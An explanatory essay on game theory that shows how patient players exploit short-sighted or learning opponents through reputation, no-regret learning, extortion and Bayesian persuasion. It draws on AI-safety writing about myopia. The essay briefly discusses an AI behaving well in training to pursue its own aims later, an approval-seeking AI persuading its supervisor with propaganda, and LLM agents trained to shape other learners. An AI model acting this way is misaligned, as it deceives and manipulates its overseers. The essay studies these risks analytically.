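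The scheme works only if the party can enforce the penalty. If the agent could refuse the penalty at the start of each episode, the party would lose 1 per press and stop offering. Each press lowers the agent's guaranteed payoff for the next episode from 0 to −10, which nothing a short-run player does in an ordinary repeated game can do.

*Open Problems with Myopia* treats pressing the button as the desirable behaviour. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, which the essay compares to an AI system behaving well during training so that it can pursue its own aims afterwards. A fully myopic system would have no obvious reason to do that, though the essay also considers agents that refrain from pressing because they expect their copies in other episodes to reason as they do. The calculations above assume an agent that takes its choices in other episodes as given.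 Such an agent's indifference to later episodes might keep it from deceiving its developers, but it also makes the agent easy to exploit for anyone who can accept a loss now in order to gain more later.

In one of the essay's variations, the agent is protected because it doesn't know which step it has reached. The penalty now falls on every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, it expects to lose more than 1 from its own press, so it doesn't press the button. If someone tells it that it is at step 300, it presses.

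### How certain the rivals would have to be

The memos would have helped the third rival if everyone had read them. When all the rivals are certain that the store is weak, and each knows that the others are certain too, they all enter and earn ½ each. Milgrom and Roberts stress that Selten's reasoning backwards from the last town depends on this shared certainty. The shared certainty changes the rivals' decisions because it changes what the store will do when they enter.

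But a rival has to be nearly certain that the store is not strong. By Kreps and Wilson's threshold of (½)ⁿ for the nth town from the end, the first of 20 rivals enters only if it thinks the chance of a strong store is below about one in a million. With 1,000 towns, the threshold is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, and nobody could be that sure about another firm's motives. Similarly, in Milgrom and Roberts's model, price wars become vanishingly rare as the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, but the chance that the threat deters entry does not shrink to zero.

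If the line of rivals never ends, even complete certainty may not be enough. Suppose everyone knows that the store is weak, and that all later rivals will stay out if it fights and enter if it accepts competition. Fighting an entrant costs the store 1 today and earns it 2 in every later town, while accepting earns it 0 throughout. It prefers to fight if

−(1 − δ) + 2δ ≥ 0

which means δ ≥ ⅓. The threat is credible, so the rivals stay out. Milgrom and Roberts point out that there are many other equilibria in this case. Knowing the store's motives therefore takes away its guarantee without ensuring that rivals can safely enter.

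Unlike the store's rivals, the restaurant's customers can benefit from a little doubt, because doubt rules out the equilibrium in which a patient restaurant chooses low effort every day.

### Taxpayers who know only the average

Better modelling does protect players whose predictions about the current round are wrong. *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2012) studies short-run players who know how often each type of patient player takes each action on average, but who assume these odds are the same in every period. The mistake is plausible because reviews and ratings usually show a firm's average performance, not the order of its good and bad days.

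One example is a game between a patient government and a series of taxpayers who each play once. The government's payoff is listed first.

| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Government audits** | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| **Government does not audit** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

A taxpayer does better by being honest if an audit is more than 80% likely. In the single-round equilibrium, the government audits 80% of the time and taxpayers cheat 20% of the time, which gives average payoffs of 3.2 to the government and −0.8 to a taxpayer. Committing to a fixed audit rate would not raise the government's payoff, because it would have to audit at least 80% of honest taxpayers to keep them honest.

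Now suppose the taxpayers assume that the audit rate is constant, and give some probability to rates slightly above 80% and to rates slightly below it. They estimate the rate from the record, and they cheat when there have been too few audits and are honest when there have been enough. The government sees the same record, so it can work out what the next taxpayer will do. It audits her when she is about to cheat and leaves her alone when she is about to be honest, so it earns 4 either way.

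Audits still happen in about 80% of rounds, so the taxpayers are right about the average audit rate. But every audit catches a cheat, so taxpayers get −2 in about 80% of rounds and 0 in the others, an average of about −1.6. That is twice the loss of taxpayers who reason exactly, and worse than the −1 they would get by always being honest.

An exact reasoner would notice that the government audits whenever the record makes cheating look attractive. She would be honest on those occasions, and the government could no longer earn 4 every time. Jehiel and Samuelson note that no equilibrium with exact reasoners gives the government that much, whatever types of government the taxpayers consider possible. In another of their examples, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a patient player can expect at most about 3.9 per round against exact reasoners but earns 5 or 7 in every round against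 coarse ones.

A player who knows that a message is false also avoids a loss. Suppose the restaurant puts a sign in its window every morning promising high effort, and then makes low effort. A customer who believes the sign buys premium and earns 0. A customer who knows that the sign goes up regardless of the kitchen's effort ignores it, buys basic and earns 1. Recognising false messages doesn't protect a customer from a true message that the sender disclosed for its effect, because a customer who interprets it correctly may still do what the sender wants.

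It can also be hard to judge a message without being affected by it. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which a system that seeks human approval plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If the supervisor reads the novel, the propaganda persuades them and they approve. If they don't read it, they are less able to predict its effect on other readers.

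### People who foresee their own impatience

Some people limit their future choices to protect themselves from their own short-sightedness. They check into alcohol clinics, or save in Christmas clubs that discourage early spending. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) take such commitment devices as evidence that people foresee their impatience, because someone who expected to behave well tomorrow would see no need for them.

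In their model, a person gives full weight to the present and a smaller weight β to everything later. With β = ½, a pleasure worth 10 is worth 5 to her now, whether it comes next week or next year. Sophisticated people know they will be just as impatient when next week comes, while naive people expect to be patient from then on.

The button shows how a commitment device could help. An agent with β = 0.05 presses today because 1 − 0.05 × 10 is positive. If it is sophisticated, it also knows that it will keep pressing and lose a total of 881 over the other 99 episodes. Today it values that loss at 5% of 881, or about 44, so it would give up as much as 44 now for a lock that disabled the button from tomorrow. A naive agent would give up nothing for the lock, because it expects to stop by itself. An agent with β = 0 would also give up nothing, however well it predicted its own behaviour, because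 the lock would bring it no benefit today.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's model requires β to be above 0, so it excludes full myopia. Even within the model, foresight doesn't always help. In their example, a cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays, and a person has β = ½. In one case she has a free ticket for one film, and in the other she has to miss one to write a report.

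| | Person with β = 1 | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film she sees with the free ticket | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Film she misses to write the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |

Foresight helps the sophisticated person with the report. She writes it on the second Saturday because she knows she would otherwise put it off until the last one. But foresight makes her do worse with the ticket. She knows that on the third Saturday she would take the film worth 8, because the one worth 13 would then feel like only 6.5. So on the second Saturday she would take the film worth 5, because the 8 would feel like 4. On the first Saturday, that 5 feels like 2.5, so she takes the film worth 3. The naive person waits for the best film until the third Saturday, then gives in and sees the one worth 8.

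A far-sighted party that wants to take advantage of an impatient one would usually offer something like the ticket, with the reward now and the loss later. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when rewards are immediate, even a slight bias towards the present can cause sophisticated people severe losses. Naive people may still do worse in such cases, because a sophisticated person who takes a small reward early may avoid a worse temptation later. O'Donoghue and Rabin also observe that sophisticated and naive people make the same one-shot choices. A fully myopic player treats every choice as one-shot, so sophistication would not change what it chooses.

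Two myopic players with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about what the patient player will do this round have the same best action, even if one knows far more about that player's plans. A better model can stop a myopic player from acting on a false belief about the present, as it would for the taxpayers or for the customer who trusts the sign. It does not protect the myopic player from an opponent who can make a harmful choice give the highest immediate payoff.

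## Steering players that learn from past payoffs

The taxpayers in Jehiel and Samuelson's example tried to predict what the government would do, though they misjudged the pattern of audits. Many players simply keep a running total of what each of their actions has earned, or would have earned, and favour the one with the highest total. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points to evidence that most advertisers' bids for space next to Bing search results are consistent with this kind of learning.

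A player that learns from past payoffs is short-sighted in a different way from the one-time diner. It wants high payoffs over the whole game, but it never considers how its own choices affect what its opponent does later. A patient player who knows this can steer it by controlling what it experiences.

### Regret

Suppose the restaurant has one regular customer, who works out each evening what both products would have earned her that day. Her regret is the difference between the most she could have earned by making the same choice every day and what she did earn:

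regret = max over a of [ sum over t of rₜ(a) ] − sum over t of rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action she took. Suppose the restaurant makes high effort on seven days out of ten. She buys premium on the first five days, four of them high-effort days, and earns 12. She buys basic on the other five, three of them high-effort days, and earns 8, for a total of 20. Buying premium every day would have earned 21 and buying basic every day 17, so her regret is 21 − 20 = 1.

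A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed action against the same opponent moves. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever its opponent does. Over a long game it therefore averages at least its guaranteed payoff, because some fixed action would have earned that much. Because regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, a restaurant customer's regret doesn't account for how the restaurant might have behaved if she had bought something else.

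### The commitment payoff without a reputation

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a patient player can get as close as it likes to its commitment payoff against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that another action, or a mix of others, always matches or beats. The patient player plays its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best one. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can't choose those responses often.

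For example, suppose the restaurant makes high effort on a random 51% of days. Premium earns the customer 1.53 on average and basic earns 1.51, so each basic purchase adds about 0.02 to her regret. If her regret after a million days is 1,000, she has bought basic on at most about 50,000 days, or 5%. The restaurant then averages at least about 2.39, close to the 2.49 it would average if she always bought premium, and the gap closes as the game gets longer.

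The reputation theorems assume that customers suspect the restaurant might be committed to such a mix. The restaurant can steer a learner who has no such suspicion. This works even if she knows the restaurant's payoffs and which day is the last, because she never uses that knowledge to reason backwards from the last day.

### How the past outweighs the present

Many common learning rules are mean-based, which means that they rarely choose an action whose total so far is well behind the best. If σₐ is the total that action a would have earned so far and T is the number of rounds in the game, a rule is mean-based if, for some small γ,

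whenever σₐ < σ_b − γT for some other action b, it plays a with probability at most γ

With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, γT is 50. After 100 days of high effort, the customer's total is 300 for premium and 200 for basic. The gap of 100 is more than γT, so she buys basic at most 5% of the time. If the restaurant then stops making an effort, premium's lead falls by 1 a day. She keeps buying premium at least 95% of the time for about 50 more days, although it now gives her a payoff of 0.

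Multiplicative weights, a standard mean-based rule, chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, a lead of 50 makes premium about 148 times as likely as basic.

The restaurant can use this lag by making high effort for the first 500 days and low effort for the last 500. Premium's lead grows to 500 and disappears only on the last day, so the customer buys premium almost every day. The restaurant earns 2 a day in the first half and 3 a day in the second, an average of about 2.5. The customer earns 3 a day and then 0, an average of about 1.5. Her regret is close to zero, because she would also have averaged 1.5 by buying either product every day.

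The restaurant can't do better than 2.5, its commitment payoff when it may randomise. Each day of high effort adds 1 to premium's lead and each day of low effort subtracts 1, so the restaurant can sell premium with low effort on only about half of all days. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that a patient player gets at most its commitment payoff against a no-regret learner with only two actions.

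### A game with three actions

The limit can fail with three actions. In the game below, adapted slightly from Deng and colleagues, the patient player chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the patient player's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The patient player earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the patient player commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. At exactly 50:50 the learner is willing to play Right, and the patient player earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, so its commitment payoff is 0.

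Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that starts with Left and then always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Patient player | Left's total at the end | Mid's total at the end | Right's total at the end | Learner plays | Patient player earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
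| 501–550 | Bottom | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 2 |

During the first half, Mid builds up a large deficit. Mid is the learner's best action in every round of the second half, but it needs all 500 of those rounds to recover. Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds, and the learner then moves to Right, where the patient player wants it. The patient player earns 900 in total, or 0.9 a round. In the original version, Left's payoff of 0.1 shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, and the patient player's average approaches 1. The patient player has to stop on time, because soon after round 1,000 the learner would switch to Mid and the patient player would lose 2 a round.

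### Swap regret

The learner in this example ends with a total of 0. Mid in every round would also have earned 0, and so would Right, so its regret is zero. Yet it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake:

swap regret = max over π of [ sum over t of ( rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ) ) ]

where π is a rule that names a replacement for each action, possibly the action itself. Here the best rule replaces Right with Mid and leaves Left alone, so the swap regret is 450.

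Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a patient player can't average more than its commitment payoff against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the patient player chose each row with some frequency. If Right were not a best response to that mix, the learner would have earned more by replacing it with another action in all those rounds. Because the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, this can be true of only a negligible share of rounds. In all other rounds the learner is best-responding to the mix it faces, and by definition the patient player can't earn more than its commitment payoff from a mix and a best response to it.

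When the learner has only two actions, ordinary regret already covers every possible swap. For a buyer choosing between a basic and a premium product, replacing basic with premium wherever she bought basic is the same as buying premium every day, and exchanging the two products gains exactly the sum of the gains from the two single replacements. A no-regret learner also limits the patient player to its commitment payoff in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner gets at least what its best fixed action would have earned, and the patient player gets only the rest.

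Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to keep a patient player from earning much more than its commitment payoff. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learning rule can suffer a swap regret of R, there is a game in which a patient player earns R/2 more in total than its commitment payoff. The game constructed in the proof gives the patient player 2ᴺ actions if the learner has N, which is 1,024 for a learner with ten, so such rules may not be exploitable in ordinary games.

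### Selling to a buyer who learns

The largest gains are in Braverman and colleagues' auctions, where a seller offers one item per round to the same buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random. It is ¼ half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which averages to ½. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of ¼ per round. The buyer keeps separate payoff totals for each value and follows a mean-based rule.

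Suppose there are 1,200 rounds and the buyer can bid either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. A bid of 1 costs nothing in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600. When her value is ½, she gains ½ from each bid of 1 in the first half and loses ½ in the second, so her total from these bids stays above zero until the end. When her value is ¼, she gains ¼ and then loses ¾, so her total falls to zero by round 800. The seller therefore collects 1 in every round from 601 to 800, and after that only when her value is ½, which is about half of the remaining 400 rounds.

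| How the seller sells | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| Buyer pays her bid, the minimum bid falls over time, and she never bids above her value | 350 |
| Free for half the game, then a price of 1 | 400 |
| Several bids with carefully timed free and expensive periods | nearly 600 |

The last figure is the items' full value to the buyer, and Braverman and colleagues prove that one such scheme works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several learning buyers.

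Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who pays 1 for an item worth ½ has no way of knowing whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. She can protect herself by never bidding above her value, in which case the seller can still beat the best fixed price but usually can't take everything. She can also compare her results with those she would have had by behaving as if the item were worth less to her. For example, when her value was ½, she would have done better to stop bidding at round 800, as she did when it was ¼. If she has no regret on this comparison either, the seller earns the most by charging the best fixed price.

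When a learner has private information of this kind, called its type, low swap regret for each type separately is not enough to protect it. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which the patient player still gets more than its commitment payoff. They propose a stricter test based on plans, each of which names an action for every type. A learner passes if its behaviour can be described as a mix of plans in which replacing one plan with another would not have raised its payoff. They proved that passing is enough to stop the patient player from beating its commitment payoff. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, proved that passing is also necessary unless some types are vanishingly rare. The general method for passing quickly comes to need a lot of computation, because a learner with ten actions and five types has 100,000 plans to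 consider.

Private information can make a learning player exploitable. Rubinstein and Zhao studied first-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays their own bid. They found that a patient bidder can't beat its commitment payoff against a mean-based rival whose value is fixed and public, but in some auctions it can if the rival's value is private and varies.

### What holds the patient player back

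To exploit a mean-based learner fully, the patient player has to plan a path for all of the learner's totals at once. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that finding a nearly optimal path against multiplicative weights is intractable in general. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every method that runs in a reasonable time will fall short of the best path by a fixed amount per round in some games. The proof uses games in which finding a good path would solve a version of the travelling salesman problem.

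This result does little to protect the learner, because it concerns the worst case in games where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and the amount it proves may be tiny. The patient player can still get its commitment payoff by playing the same mixed strategy every round. Researchers have also found efficient methods for auctions, contracts, persuasion and games in which each side has two actions.

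Not knowing the learner's payoffs may be a bigger obstacle. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds a patient player needs to find a strategy close to its best commitment grows exponentially with the number of its own actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate simulator, which predicts the learner's next move from the history, reduces this to a polynomial number, even counting the rounds played against the simulator.

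A predictor helps less when its quality is unknown. Handina and colleagues prove that in some games no strategy can both come close to the commitment payoff whenever the advice is good and have no regret whenever it is bad. Checking the advice can take as many rounds as finding the commitment strategy without it. Games in which each side has only two actions are an exception, because the patient player can try mixes slightly on either side of the recommended one and see whether the learner's response changes.

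### Extortion

A no-regret learner that chooses between cooperating and cheating in the prisoner's dilemma ends up cheating nearly always, because cheating earns more whatever the other player does. A player may instead adjust a rule, such as how often to cooperate after the other player cooperates, and judge each version by its long-run average score. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a patient player can extort this second kind of learner.

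In one numerical example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns 0. The extortioner aims for a gain above 1 that is three times the learner's, and it chooses each move based only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff, E | Learner's payoff, L | (E − 1) − 3(L − 1) | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
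|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both cheated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove that this works with determinants, but there is a shorter argument. Count cooperation as 1 and cheating as 0, and subtract what the extortioner just did from its chance of cooperating next. The result in each row is the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't rise or fall forever. So the fourth column also averages zero, which means that

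average of E − 1 = 3 × (average of L − 1)

whatever the learner does.

| How often the learner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| At random, half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Each time the learner raises its own score by cooperating more, the extortioner gains three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated learners that took small steps towards a higher score against an extortioner with a factor of 5 instead of 3. All ten runs they plot ended in full cooperation, with scores of 1.59 for the learner and 3.94 for the extortioner, but they did not prove that every learning path ends this way. A patient player can also fix the learner's score. If its chances of cooperating after the four outcomes are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the learner averages exactly 2 whatever it does. By slowly changing the score it sets, the patient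 player could reward any behaviour.

Extortion needs a player that looks beyond the current round but doesn't expect the extortioner to change its strategy in response. A fully myopic player cheats in every round, so the extortioner gets only 1. A player that understands the extortioner and expects it to respond faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which it can refuse by cheating. At an extortion factor of 3, the learner loses 0.91 a round by refusing and the extortioner loses 2.73, so the extortioner has reason to offer better terms. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, refusal hurts both players and changes nothing.

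*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment that fits this account. When people played long enough and knew that their opponent was a computer, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may see little point in refusing to cooperate with a program whose strategy won't change.

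### Training agents to shape other learners

Press and Dyson found their strategies with algebra, whereas machine-learning researchers train agents to find ways of influencing other learners, an approach called opponent shaping. In ordinary training, each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings, and two such agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn to cheat constantly. A 2018 method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) makes each agent account for how its behaviour will change its opponent's next update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and cheats only after the other player does.

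LOLA looks only one update ahead and requires a model of how its opponent learns. A 2022 successor, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, removes both limits by treating many of the opponent's updates as a single game and rewarding the shaping agent for its total payoff across them.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this idea to two copies of a small language model. One copy, the learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, on its total payoff, so its training favoured changing the learner in ways that helped the shaper. When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up cheating and scored 1 a round each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper scored about 3.96 a round and the learner about 0.1.

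The learner could have guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 by always cheating, so it was not a no-regret learner, and the protections proved for such learners did not apply to it. Its training method, a common form of reinforcement learning, doesn't guarantee low regret. It is unclear how far the result extends, because the model was small, answered with a single letter and did no step-by-step reasoning. The result also matters only for AI systems that keep updating on what they earn from the party steering them.

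Shaping can also help the learner. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can get a smaller, safer payoff by hunting hare alone. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that a shaper in this game led the learner towards coordination and raised the two players' combined payoff.

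## Long-lived senders persuading short-lived receivers

The patient players so far have influenced others through their actions. A player who knows something others don't can also influence them by choosing what they find out. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence a decision: change what the person gains from each choice, make one choice easier, or provide information. Economists call the third way persuasion. The sender controls the information, and the receiver sees it and then acts.

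*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a receiver who knows exactly how the sender selects information and draws the correct conclusions from it. Her beliefs are right on average, so the sender can't fool her in the ordinary sense, but the sender can still change what she does.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. He must by law report the full result, and the judge knows the design.

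Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and some of the innocent ones. The judge convicts a flagged defendant if at least half of those flagged are guilty.

| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Finds the truth every time | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Flags the 30 guilty and 14 innocent | 44 | 14 | 86 |
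| Flags the 30 guilty and 29 innocent | 59 | 29 | 71 |
| Flags the 30 guilty and 30 innocent | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Flags the 30 guilty and 31 innocent | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are correct 70% of the time, as often as if she had seen no evidence. A flagged defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts, as the prosecutor wants. If she acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor could flag one fewer innocent person and get 59 convictions.

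The judge is no worse off than she would be without an investigation, so by that benchmark the prosecutor hasn't exploited her. But the 30 innocent people he gets convicted lose a great deal, and they have no say in how she weighs the evidence.

### Finding the best design

Evidence that sometimes raises the judge's belief in guilt must at other times lower it. Under the best design, her belief is 0 in 40% of cases and one half in the other 60%, and the average is

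0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

which is the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction. For any set of beliefs that averages out to the starting belief, some investigation produces it.

This lets us solve the sender's problem with a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from one half upwards. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, then stays at 1. The string's height at the starting belief is the most the prosecutor can get, which is 0.6 for a starting belief of 30%. The best investigation leaves the judge with a belief of either 0 or one half, the two ends of the sloping part of the string. Economists call this method concavification because the string traces the lowest concave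 curve that lies on or above the graph.

The sender gains from persuasion wherever the string lies above the graph. The sender does best to reveal nothing if its payoff curves downwards at every belief, like a dome, and to reveal everything if its payoff curves upwards at every belief, like a bowl.

In the same drawing, if the judge convicted only when guilt was 90% likely, the string would reach 1 at 0.9 instead of 0.5. The prosecutor could then get 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and about 97 verdicts would be correct. But a judge who handles one case and considers both kinds of error equally bad won't keep to that standard. She does better to convict a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty, and the benefit of refusing would go to later judges.

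### An advisor and a line of investors

A long-lived sender has to consider whether what it reveals today will make tomorrow's receivers harder to persuade. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2014) studies an advisor who earns a fee whenever an investor invests. The state of the market changes at random, and investors learn about it only from the advisor. Each investor knows the advisor's disclosure rule and all earlier messages, and invests whenever the expected profit today is at least zero. Renault and colleagues note that this setup covers short-lived investors as well as large crowds of investors.

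Under the greedy policy, the advisor makes investment as likely as possible in each round and reveals no more than this requires. If the investor is already willing to invest, the advisor says nothing, because it could reveal the same information tomorrow.

For example, suppose an investor gains 1 by investing in a good market and loses 1 by investing in a bad one. Each day the market stays as it was with probability 50%. Otherwise its state is redrawn, with a 30% chance of being good. On the first day the investor faces the judge's problem, so the advisor can get her to invest with probability 60%.

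| What yesterday's investor believed after the message | Today's belief before any message | Chance of investment today |
|---|---|---|
| Good market 50% likely (she invested) | 40% | 80% |
| Market certainly bad (she stayed out) | 15% | 30% |

The average chance on the second day is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, and it stays at 60% every day after that. The advisor therefore does as well as if each day had a separate market that nobody had learned anything about. The investors invest only at even odds, so they make nothing on average, whereas with full information they would average 0.3 a day.

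Renault and colleagues prove that when the market has only two states, the greedy policy is optimal for any starting belief and any discount factor. So an advisor who plans for decades and one who wants only today's fee behave the same way.

With three states, patience can matter. Their counterexample has a good state, a mildly bad state in which investors lose very little, and a very bad state. In a version with round numbers, the state is good with a 2% chance at first and very bad otherwise. Each day there is a 50% chance that the market moves permanently to the mildly bad state. The greedy advisor pools the 2% chance of the good state with a 2% chance of the very bad state, which gets investment 4% of the time on the first day. If the investor stays out then, she has learned that the good state is impossible and never invests. A patient advisor says nothing on the first day. By the second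 day the mildly bad state is 50% likely, and pooling all of it with the remaining 1% chance of the good state is enough to make investing attractive. Investment on the second day is then about 50% likely. The advisor has only a little good news and does better to save it until it can produce more investment.

Cases like this seem unusual. When a market's state changes only at random shocks and the new state doesn't depend on the old one, the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states if the starting belief equals the long-run average. From any other starting belief, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy.

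### The delayed beep

Ely (2017), in *Beeps*, reaches a similar policy in a different way. A worker knows that emails arrive at random, and he stops to check once he thinks it more than 50% likely that one is waiting. His employer sees the emails arrive, controls the computer's alert sound and wants him to keep working as long as possible. The formulas in Ely's appendix give the following averages if one email arrives per hour.

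| Rule for the beep | Average time before he checks |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Beep at once, but only for a random three quarters of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 minutes |

With no beep, the worker's suspicion that an email has arrived reaches 50% after 42 minutes. If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, silence means there is none, so he keeps working until the first one comes. If it beeps 42 minutes after the email arrives, he works for the first 42 minutes, as he would with no beep. After that, silence means that no email had arrived up to 42 minutes ago, so the chance that one has arrived since is exactly 50%, and he keeps working. He knows the rule, and each moment of work is his best choice given what he has heard.

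This policy is also greedy, because the employer says nothing while the worker is willing to work and afterwards reveals just enough to keep him at the threshold. Ely also gives a case with two states where the best policy is not greedy. A worker who is certain there is no email produces 1.25 an hour, one who thinks an email is possible but no more than 50% likely produces 1, and one who thinks it more than 50% likely produces nothing. An employer who cared only about the present would move the worker's belief that there is an email to either 0 or one half. A patient employer moves it to either 0 or a positive level below one half. The employer then stays silent until the belief reaches one half, and uses the delayed beep from then on.

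How much a sender should reveal also depends on what it wants. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) considers a sender who learns about a product over time and wants a customer to adopt it once. If this sender is impatient enough, its best policy is to reveal everything it knows in every period until the customer adopts.

### Receivers who come back

A short-lived receiver cares only about the information in today's message, but a long-lived receiver also values future messages, which gives the sender another way to influence her. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) analyses a sender and receiver in a lasting relationship. The sender's best policy is to report the state with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually vanishes. Even when the receiver knows the current state, the sender can influence her by threatening to hide later changes in it.

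So the sender loses a tool when its receivers are short-lived, though its planning becomes much simpler. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) studies an advisor whose advice affects which situation the agent will be in next. If the agent is myopic, the advisor can plan as if it chose the agent's actions, provided that each action it recommends is the agent's best choice at that moment. The advisor can compute the best such plan quickly, but finding even a nearly optimal plan against a far-sighted agent is intractable in general.

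### When the sender can't bind itself

Every result so far assumes that the sender sticks to its design and that the receiver knows this. Suppose the prosecutor investigates in private and can then report whatever he likes. He would flag everyone, so the judge would ignore his reports and acquit everyone. He would get no convictions, although an investigation that always found the truth would have got him 30.

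Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that the assumption is strong, but list settings where it is roughly right. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance, so anyone can see the design. A school can fix a coarse grading scale, and a drinks company can hold its taste test in public. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the equilibrium outcomes are the same if the sender can hide results, as long as the receiver knows the design and can verify whatever the sender does report. No other rules of communication can give the sender more, so 60 convictions per 100 is the most the prosecutor can get.

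In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a biased adviser wants a decision-maker to delay, and can commit to the design of the current period's test but not to the design of later ones. If the bias is small, the adviser does as well as it would with full commitment. If the bias is large, the adviser releases information a little at a time, whereas with full commitment it would reveal everything at once after a delay.

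### A record of honesty

Kamenica and Gentzkow mention reputation as an informal kind of commitment. Whether it works for a patient prosecutor depends on what later judges can see.

Suppose each case has a new judge, and the truth about each defendant eventually comes out. Judges believe the prosecutor as long as he has never flagged an innocent person, and ignore him for ever after the first false flag. He then gets a conviction in 30% of cases. Faced with an innocent defendant, he could gain 1 today by lying and would lose 0.3 in every later case, so he stays honest if

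δ × 0.3 ≥ 1 − δ

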